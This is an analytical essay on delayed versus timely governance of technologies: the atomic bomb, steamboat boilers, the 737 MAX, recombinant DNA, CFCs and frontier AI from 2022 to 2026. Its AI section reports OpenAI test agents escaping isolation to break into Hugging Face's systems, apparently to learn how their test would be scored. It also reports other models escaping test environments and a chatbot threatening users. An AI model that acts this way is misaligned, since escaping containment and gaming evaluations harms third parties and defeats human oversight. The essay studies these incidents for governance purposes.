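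Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin have argued that Truman did make "a real decision", by choosing between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Alperovitz thinks the wish to impress Moscow weighed heavily in that decision. Stimson's diary offers some support for this view. In May 1945 he called the bomb a "royal straight flush", and later a "master card", in dealings with the Soviet Union. Truman told a former ambassador that month that he wanted to delay meeting Stalin until after the test. The Americans had also intercepted Japanese messages seeking Soviet mediation, and several American officials wanted to promise that Japan could keep its emperor. Byrnes opposed the promise, and the final demand for surrender left it out.

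The historians Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko, however, deny that the timing of Potsdam had anything to do with intimidating the Soviets. Herbert Bix thinks Japan's leaders would probably not have surrendered even with a guarantee for the emperor, and the intercepts show the foreign minister rejecting unconditional surrender in July. Stimson defended the use of the bomb by arguing that an invasion might have caused over a million American casualties, a figure historians have disputed ever since.

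These positions overlap more than they first appear to. Leaders can think hard about what a weapon will do for them without asking whether to use it. The evidence for deliberate choice is strongest on surrender terms, warnings and what to tell Stalin. Robert Norris seems about right in describing the use of the bomb itself as "a decision not to override previous plans to use the bomb". To stop it, a president who had just taken office would have had to overrule nearly everyone who understood the project, during a war that most Americans wanted to end quickly.

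### How well the premises fit

Competition had most of its effect early. Fear of Germany explains why the United States started when it did and spent so freely, but the hurry of 1945 came from the war with Japan and from plans already under way. Rivalry with the Soviet Union later hindered preparation, because any serious offer to Moscow meant giving up some of a lead that Byrnes and Groves valued. Groves's estimate that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb made that lead look much more valuable than it was.

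There is little evidence of political short-termism before Hiroshima. Bush, Conant and Stimson all asked for preparation on their own initiative, and the president didn't have to fear voters' reactions because they didn't know about the bomb. Public opinion may have mattered in the autumn of 1945, when Truman publicly ruled out sharing the bomb's engineering details soon after opinion polls showed opposition to sharing, though he may simply have agreed with the public.

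Institutions could move quickly, as the army did when it went from its first test to its first attack in three weeks. But a few senior people had too little attention to spare. Roosevelt was in failing health and running a world war, and Stimson, at 77, told Bush that he couldn't get the president's serious attention on other difficult problems either. Secrecy made the shortage worse because it kept the State Department and Congress from helping, prevented Rotblat from explaining why he had left the project, and left Truman to learn about the bomb while he was learning to be president. More staff would have helped only if the government had told them what they were working on.

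Roosevelt nevertheless made a deliberate choice about control at Hyde Park. He had heard Bohr's case and chose Churchill's. How carefully he considered it is debatable, because he decided without the advisers who had studied the subject. The simpler explanation for this episode is that the two leaders preferred a monopoly.

The idea of lock-in fits this case only partly. Once the Soviet programme had become a national priority and the United States was building up a stockpile, abolishing the weapon was much harder than it would have been in 1944, but other kinds of control remained possible. Truman took personal charge of the bomb four days after Hiroshima, and Wellerstein credits him with helping to establish the habit of not using it.

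The bomb is a poor guide to commercial technologies because it was developed and used in wartime. A company that delays a product loses sales, whereas Stimson believed that more soldiers would die if the bomb was delayed. The law required secrecy, and the immediate harm was intended. The scientists also took precautions against the accidents they could foresee, including radiation injuries to their own aircrews, so they were unprepared mainly for how governments would deal with each other afterwards.

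From 1946 to 1949, negotiators worked without these pressures. They had peace, a public debate and a detailed plan, and they still failed. An extra year before Hiroshima would therefore probably have made little difference unless the Americans and the Soviets had spent it talking to each other, as Bohr had asked.

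## Other cases of late and timely control

Unlike the atomic bomb, most technologies reach the public in peacetime, from companies and laboratories that don't want to hurt anyone. Four cases show how far the same pressures operate in those conditions. Control came late for steamboat boilers in the nineteenth-century United States and for the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. It came early for experiments that join DNA from different organisms, and fairly early for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

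### Steamboat boilers

Steamboat traffic on the Mississippi and the other western rivers grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852. Fast boats attracted customers, and building up steam again took time, so crews kept the fires burning at each landing. But the pumps that fed water to the boilers usually ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, the fire heated bare metal, and the weakened boiler could burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives this as the reason most explosions happened at or near docks.

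Officials knew about the danger early. Philadelphia's city council investigated an explosion in 1817, according to Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*. In 1824, after an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people, the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines. Members had almost no information about boilers and little time left in the session, and they dropped the idea, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

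Another explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers ran experiments, which included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. They showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. They also found that spraying water into overheated steam lowered the pressure, although many engineers believed the water would flash into steam and burst the boiler.

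In 1838 three steamboat explosions in less than three months killed more than 300 people, and that July the U.S. *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law. It required steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. The owner paid the inspector $5 each time, and the inspector only had to give an opinion on whether the boiler was sound, because the act specified no test. A crew member whose negligence killed someone could go to prison for ten years, and courts were to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

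Less than two years later, in March 1840, the Senate Committee on Commerce reported that some inspectors had issued certificates without going on board. The law didn't allow anyone to dismiss them. Its rule that crews open the safety valve at every stop may have made matters worse, because, as the committee pointed out, this used up the water faster unless someone kept pumping in more. The committee still relied partly on the theory about flashing steam that the Franklin Institute had disproved. The Institute had printed only 500 separate copies of its report.

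The U.S. Congress passed a much stronger law for passenger boats in 1852. Inspectors now had to understand boilers. Once a year they filled each boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the level they would allow in service. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and checked that the pumps could supply enough water even when the boat was stopped.

Averaging the annual figures in Langlois and colleagues' data for the western rivers gives these rates:

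| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths from explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1834–38 | 23 | 250 |
| 1839–43 | 10 | 83 |
| 1848–52 | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

River travel was becoming safer before the federal government did anything effective, as builders and crews improved their equipment. Langlois and colleagues found no statistically significant effect from the first act, despite the apparently large improvement after 1838. After allowing for the trend and for changes in the boats, they estimated that the second act reduced explosions by about 65 per cent and deaths by about 83 per cent. Their projection of the earlier trend implies about 130 explosions on these rivers between 1853 and 1860, compared with the roughly 47 that occurred.

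They nevertheless suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. That is possible, but they measured only the effect of the rules, and hardly anyone on the rivers read the research until the government circulated a summary in 1849. By their figures, about 1,500 people died in boiler explosions on the western rivers in the fourteen years between the two acts. Many of them would probably have lived if Congress had required proper tests in 1838.

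The 1852 act didn't cover freight boats, and its nine supervising inspectors had no single head. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, a steamboat with room for 376 passengers, left Vicksburg with more than 2,400 people on board and a damaged boiler that its captain hadn't taken the time to repair properly. It exploded near Memphis, and by some estimates 1,800 people died. Congress put the inspectors under a central office in 1871.

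### The Boeing 737 MAX

By the twenty-first century the United States had a permanent aviation regulator and one of the safest transport systems in the world. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with engines that would burn about 15 per cent less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft to replace the 737, a design from the 1960s. In July 2011 American Airlines, an important Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets, and within weeks Boeing had committed to putting new engines on the 737 instead.

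Boeing could not beat Airbus to market. Airbus's A320neo entered service in January 2016 and Boeing's 737 MAX in May 2017. Boeing hurried because airlines keep their fleets for decades, so a customer that switched to Airbus might not come back. Boeing was the laggard in the race models, the competitor that loses the most from delay.

Airlines also wanted to avoid retraining their pilots, so Boeing tried to make the MAX similar enough to older 737s that pilots of those planes would need only a short computer course. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. This gave Boeing a reason to avoid any change that pilots would have to learn about.

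The new engines were larger, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, where they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor's reading of the angle of the oncoming air. If that reading was false, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

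According to notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting, describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012.

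The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. They know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays them. In a 2016 survey of these employees at Boeing, about two in five said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful that year, and some of the FAA staff responsible for certification and training never learned how much it had changed.

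The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 by amending its approval of earlier 737s. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the MAX was the twelfth variant of the original 737. A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

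The FAA and Boeing knew about the danger before the second 737 MAX crash. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It told pilots how to respond to a fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later.

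The House committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, released in September 2020, identified five main factors, including production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, and a culture of concealment (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). The report also criticized "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

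The committee's Democratic majority wrote that report, and other inquiries had a different emphasis. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor and crew mistakes. An expert committee appointed by the US transport secretary defended delegation in January 2020, and thought certifying the MAX as an all-new aircraft would not have made it safer. But delegation depends on the manufacturer telling the regulator what it has changed. In 2021 Boeing admitted to prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial.

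Safe alternatives had been available. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a problem, and can't overpower the pilots. The FAA required simulator training before it let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The grounding cost Boeing about 20 billion dollars, far more than it could have saved by avoiding that training, so self-interest alone should have made it careful. Its managers evidently thought a crash was too unlikely to matter.

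### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that researchers could join pieces of DNA from different sources and have bacteria copy the result. Laboratories could now race to study genes in ways that had been impossible a year earlier. Some biologists worried that this work might also produce something dangerous. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed a plan to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

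Berg gathered seven scientists in April 1974, and their open letter appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July. It asked researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments involving animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more poisonous or resistant to drugs. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biology, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and it proposed an international meeting. The moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

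About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. Most of them agreed to resume work, with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. The more dangerous material would require sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and some experiments would have to wait. The NIH's new advisory committee first met immediately after the conference, and the agency issued similar guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter.

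Scientists who were competing for credit had an obvious reason to cheat. Several things probably kept them from doing so:

- The pause covered only a few kinds of experiment and would last only until the conference, so a laboratory had plenty of other work to do.
- It applied to everyone at once, and nobody fell behind by observing it.
- Few laboratories had the skills or materials. Cohen, who supplied others with the DNA they needed to get started, asked them to promise not to do the riskiest experiments.
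- A scientist who broke the pause could hardly publish the result, and publication was the prize. The same agency that was writing the rules also paid for much of the research.

These reasons applied less to companies and hardly at all to secret government laboratories. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The Soviet Union was meanwhile expanding a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, so "universally observed" can refer only to research that outsiders could see.

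Critics of Asilomar say the scientists defined the problem too narrowly. The scientists concentrated on laboratory accidents and deliberately set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. They said little about who would own the technology, even though one of the organisers knew about the patent. They also gave little voice to the people who lived near the laboratories. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A panel of residents studied the question for months before the city let the experiments proceed under its own rules.

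Other critics think the scientists worried too much. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted signing. Researchers found no sign of the harm they had feared, and the NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978. There may have been no disaster to prevent, so Asilomar can't show that early control prevented one. But it does show that competitors can pause long enough to think, and that a regulator can loosen its rules as it learns.

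### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had been on sale for more than forty years before anyone suspected they were dangerous. Thomas Midgley, who also introduced lead into petrol, developed them around 1930 as refrigerator coolants. They replaced gases that could poison people or catch fire, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam.

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, explained what might happen to CFCs after people released them. The gases are so stable that they survive until they drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom then attacks ozone, the gas that shields the ground from much of that light:

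$$\mathrm{Cl} + \mathrm{O_3} \rightarrow \mathrm{ClO} + \mathrm{O_2}, \qquad \mathrm{ClO} + \mathrm{O} \rightarrow \mathrm{Cl} + \mathrm{O_2}.$$

Chlorine from CFCs is released again after it reacts with ozone, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs also last for decades. If a government waited for clear damage before restricting them, the CFCs already in the atmosphere would cause much more, which is the hardest form of the Collingridge dilemma.

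Producers called the hypothesis speculative, but consumers could easily switch to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. Sales of CFC aerosols in the United States fell even before the government banned most of them in 1978. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world market, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when it thought further regulation was unlikely and the substitutes seemed too expensive.

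British scientists reported in May 1985 that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply each spring. No model had predicted this, and in 1987 researchers were still arguing about the cause. The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in September of that year therefore acted on incomplete evidence. The treaty took effect in January 1989 and required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it as the evidence improved, and agreed in 1992 that industrial countries would stop producing CFCs by 1996.

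DuPont had switched to supporting international limits in 1986. Some historians emphasise the science and the fear of stricter national laws. Others point out that a large chemical company stood to gain from selling expensive substitutes once its competitors could no longer sell cheap CFCs. Both motives probably mattered, though the second depended on the treaty. Before 1987, a company that invested in substitutes risked losing sales to one that didn't, whereas a worldwide limit created a new market in which investing early was profitable. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that refused to join and gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. A fund set up in 1990 helped them pay for the change.

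Because of the Montreal Protocol, CFC levels in the atmosphere have been falling for decades. A team led by the chemist Susan Solomon reported in 2016 that the Antarctic ozone hole in September had shrunk by more than 4 million square kilometres since 2000. A United Nations panel expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Monitoring also revealed a serious violation of the treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again. Some of the substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to limit those as well.

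### What separated the cases

| | Steamboat boilers | 737 MAX | Recombinant DNA | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained from haste | Owners of fast boats | Boeing, which was behind Airbus | Laboratories seeking credit | Producers of substitutes, once limits were likely |
| Danger known | 1817 | Late 2018, with earlier signs inside Boeing | 1973 | 1974 |
| Binding control | 1852 | March 2019 | 1976, for NIH-funded work | 1989 |
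| What moved it | Repeated explosions | The second crash | The scientists' own letter | The hypothesis, the Antarctic hole and the prospect of substitutes |
| Harm first | More than 3,000 deaths by 1848 | 346 deaths | None known | Ozone loss that will take decades to repair |

Of the four cases, the 737 MAX drew the fastest response. The FAA grounded it less than five months after the first crash, but that was too late for the passengers on the second flight. Governments took nearly fifteen years to put a treaty on CFCs into force, which was still early enough to prevent most of the damage that CFCs would have done. A regulator therefore needs to compare its speed with the speed of the harm, because the length of the delay alone doesn't show whether it acted in time.

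A small group can reach an agreement more easily than a large one if somebody proposes it, and the small number of parties helped in the timely cases. Berg could reach most of the relevant laboratories through two journals, and a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. But the airliner case also involved a small group. Only two companies made large numbers of airliners of this size, and their rivalry was intense because each order that one lost went to the other.

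Visible harm is even less reliable as a prompt for timely control. Steamboat explosions were highly visible, yet Congress took decades to pass an effective law. The biologists acted before anyone had been hurt. Disasters seem to make legislators pass a law quickly, as in 1838, without giving them the knowledge to write one that works.

Substitutes mattered a great deal in controlling CFCs, and researchers could tolerate the pause in biology because they had other experiments to do. Boeing also had alternatives, a second sensor and a few hours of simulator training, but avoided them because the training would have reduced its sales. The existence of a safer option matters less than whether a company would lose to its rivals by choosing it.

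Independent expertise is the explanation that best fits all four cases. Steamboats became much safer once inspectors understood boilers and had to test them. With the MAX, the FAA relied on Boeing for knowledge it needed to check Boeing's work. The NIH had its own scientists and outside advisers, and the Montreal Protocol set up panels that regularly reassessed the evidence and the available technology.

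The timely controls also applied to all rivals. Every laboratory paused at once, and every major producer of CFCs faced limits. Even the 1852 steamboat law may have worked partly in this way. Langlois and colleagues note that owners pushed for engineers to be licensed, and suggest that licensing may have removed the temptation to hire unqualified ones. Shared limits directly address the first premise, because a competitor does not fall behind by slowing down if its rivals slow down too.

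These comparisons can suggest causes but can't establish them, because there are only four cases and at least five possible explanations, and the cases weren't chosen at random.

### The cases nobody remembers

Historians write about disasters more often than about technologies that regulators handled competently, so the cases that people remember overstate how often governance lags. Suppose that control comes late for a share $p$ of technologies. If a late case has a chance $a$ of becoming well known and a timely one has a chance $b$, then the share of late cases among the well-known ones is

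$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

If only 10 per cent of technologies are controlled late ($p$), but half of those become famous ($a$) compared with 2 per cent of the rest ($b$), about 74 per cent of the famous cases will be late ones. Nobody knows the real values of $a$ and $b$, and there is no list of all technologies from which to estimate $p$. A list of late cases can also understate the problem, because it leaves out any harm that nobody has yet connected with its cause. Researchers can therefore use famous failures to study how control comes late, but not to estimate how often it does.

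Technologies that people gave up are especially easy to forget. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began never produced a weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas thinks that people explain away such cases by assuming that the technology could never have worked. He admits that the motives varied. Some governments acted out of concern about risk, but others found the technology too expensive or quarrelled among themselves. In England, people neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, so that case is not evidence about whether institutions can govern.

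The research group AI Impacts has tried to study restraint more systematically. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that it has investigated:

- **Geoengineering**, here meaning the release of particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It might be worth 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by the middle of the century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented even small experiments.
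- **Nuclear power**, which several countries have banned or made very expensive. The estimated cost of doing without it is 1 to 10 billion dollars and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- **Vaccine challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. These might have brought forward the Covid-19 vaccines by more than a month, but ethics boards and long-standing norms discouraged them.

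Technologies aren't always pursued, even when the incentives are large. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of the restraint to social norms, especially when enforceable rules support them, and to the influence of small scientific communities on young technologies. That influence can end suddenly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it increased more than twentyfold within two years. According to the same analysis, regulators are cautious because they are blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. The Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had the opposite incentive, because holding up an approval would cost their employer money.

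The three cases are only a partial correction. AI Impacts found its candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, so they aren't a representative sample either. CFCs are on its longer list of cases it hasn't investigated. The estimates are rough, and the group's figures for the lives that earlier Covid-19 vaccines could have saved range from "many thousands" to a million across its own pages.

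Restraint can be bad governance too. If the estimates for nuclear power are even roughly right, some countries avoided a technology that would have saved lives, which is the kind of mistake Thierer worries about. Restrictions can also become self-perpetuating. Opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but nobody can show that without experiments.

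The most important limit of these cases is that the temptation to deploy each technology was much smaller than its total benefit to society. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone nearby, but the builder of the plant can't charge them for it. Pfizer might have earned little extra by selling its vaccine two months earlier, because demand was not going away. Also, none of these technologies would have given the first country or company to use it lasting power over its rivals.

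## Artificial intelligence, 2022 to 2026

Frontier AI appears to offer its makers large profits and lasting power over rivals. Anthropic, a leading American developer, sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) puts the company's valuation in that sale at 1.5 trillion dollars. Politicians in several countries also believe that whoever leads in AI will have a military advantage. Competition should therefore be especially likely to push deployment ahead of preparation in AI.

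### The rush after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and called it a research preview. Google had a similar chatbot but had not released it, partly because such systems state falsehoods confidently and could have hurt the company's reputation. The New York Times reported that Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Google announced a rival product, Bard, on 6 February 2023. A day later Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and its chief executive said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

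An advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users until Microsoft limited the length of conversations. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that Google employees had advised against launching Bard and that a senior manager had overruled her team's risk assessment.

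Anthropic finished an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. It released Claude in March 2023. So at least two companies waited until another company had released first, then soon followed, as premise 1 predicts. The harm was small, though, and the companies could correct their products within days, so releasing early may have been a reasonable risk.

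In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had limited safety testing of GPT-4o to about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said that the schedule had been stressful but that it hadn't cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers now had only days to examine a new OpenAI model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had automated many of its tests, which would explain some of the difference. Both reports relied mostly on unnamed insiders.

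That same month OpenAI adopted a policy that allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more careful than the rival.

### Anthropic changes its pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards couldn't keep up, but it dropped that promise in a new policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic did commit to publishing plans for its safety work and regular risk reports.

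In the formal race models, too, a leader with a narrow lead takes more risk to keep it. The policy can reasonably be defended, because nobody is safer if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place. But every company with close rivals can make the same argument. A condition that depends on a comfortable lead is least likely to be met when the race is tightest, which is when a pause would matter most. The title of Transformer's account of the change, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), proved too strong, since Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work later that year.

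### Harm before release

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.) OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

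Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, but Anthropic's chief executive gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicted that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. This is a guess by the head of a rival company. But he acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from Google and Meta also escaped their testing environments that summer, so bad management at OpenAI can't explain all of these incidents.

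Many rules apply only once a developer releases a model. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before release, which left the Hugging Face attack in a "murky area for enforcement", according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express. California's law goes a little further by requiring large developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

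The harm here came from testing, which is itself a kind of preparation. A capable agent can damage outsiders before anyone has decided to deploy it. The argument overlooks this because it compares the date of deployment with the date when preparation is complete, which assumes that little can go wrong before deployment. A regulator who demanded more tests before release, without saying how developers should isolate a model during them, might make such accidents more likely. Safeguards need to be ready by the time a developer first gives a model tools that could reach someone else's systems.

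### A testing bill waits for an election

In April 2026, three months before the attack, Anthropic warned that its new model Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, read the warning and walked across the chamber during votes that day to talk to Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI. The two quickly drafted a bill to require safety testing.

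On 4 June they published a 269-page draft that also covered many other subjects. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives its main safety terms. Frontier developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing severe risks and hire licensed auditors every six months. Each violation could cost up to a million dollars a day. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than a billion dollars in property damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful action by the AI itself.

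Trahan and Obernolte introduced the safety provisions separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk".

By late September the bill had no vote in sight, for several reasons:

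- Some members wanted to leave a technically complicated subject until after the midterm elections in November.
- Others were reluctant to restrict an industry that President Trump wanted to keep free of regulation. Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".
- The original draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, so its authors had to split it up, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains. The parts that went to the science committee got through it in the summer and then waited for time on the House floor.
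- The bill would have overridden some state laws for three years, which cost it support among safety campaigners and some Democrats.
- Companies lobbied hard, and members argued over the details and revised the text several times.

The first reason looks like political short-termism. The problem with the committees is their capacity to make decisions, and the dispute over state laws is an ordinary disagreement that more time might settle. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, came closer to a considered refusal. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him saying that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its "edge to China". But the House never voted, and several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, three days after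 Amodei publicly asked for a slowdown.

The members who waited may have misread the voters, as state legislators did on disaster preparedness. The midterm campaign was partly a backlash against AI, and the Democrats won both chambers. However, much of the anger was about data centres, which 61 per cent of likely voters opposed in a New York Times poll. People who don't want a data centre nearby may have no opinion about testing models for dangerous abilities.

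Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. On 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). There was still no comprehensive federal law on 2 December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described the dispute over state powers. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," a Utah legislator said of the proposed freeze.

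A new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Reporter Rebecca Kern thinks Democrats could push for stronger safeguards next year instead of accepting the current compromise. Members who waited for the election would then have a better reason to wait again. Stanton (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the new majority may also face a hostile White House.

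### State laws and a voluntary accord

Some states acted sooner. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) summarises the three main laws. California's applies to models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and creates an oversight office. Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits, but these don't begin until 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws.

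The federal government has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that a frontier AI bill there was "unfixable". A Republican had written the bill and a state House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). None of the four premises describes a case where one institution is ready to decide and a more powerful one obstructs it.

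On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

Like the biologists' pause of 1974, the accord covers several rivals at once. But nobody has the leverage over these companies that the National Institutes of Health had over the researchers it funded. The government's AI testing centre can test models only if developers agree. Kornbluh puts its budget at about 10 million dollars a year, compared with 2.1 billion for the FDA's oversight of drugs. The June draft would have authorised 100 million dollars a year for the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

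### What the companies held back

A simple version of premise 1 would predict that close rivals never wait. In 2026 two of the closest did so repeatedly.

| Announced or reported | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June, by Amodei's account |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
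| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Most other work in which its most capable models use tools | Until it had more safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October | No new date given |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

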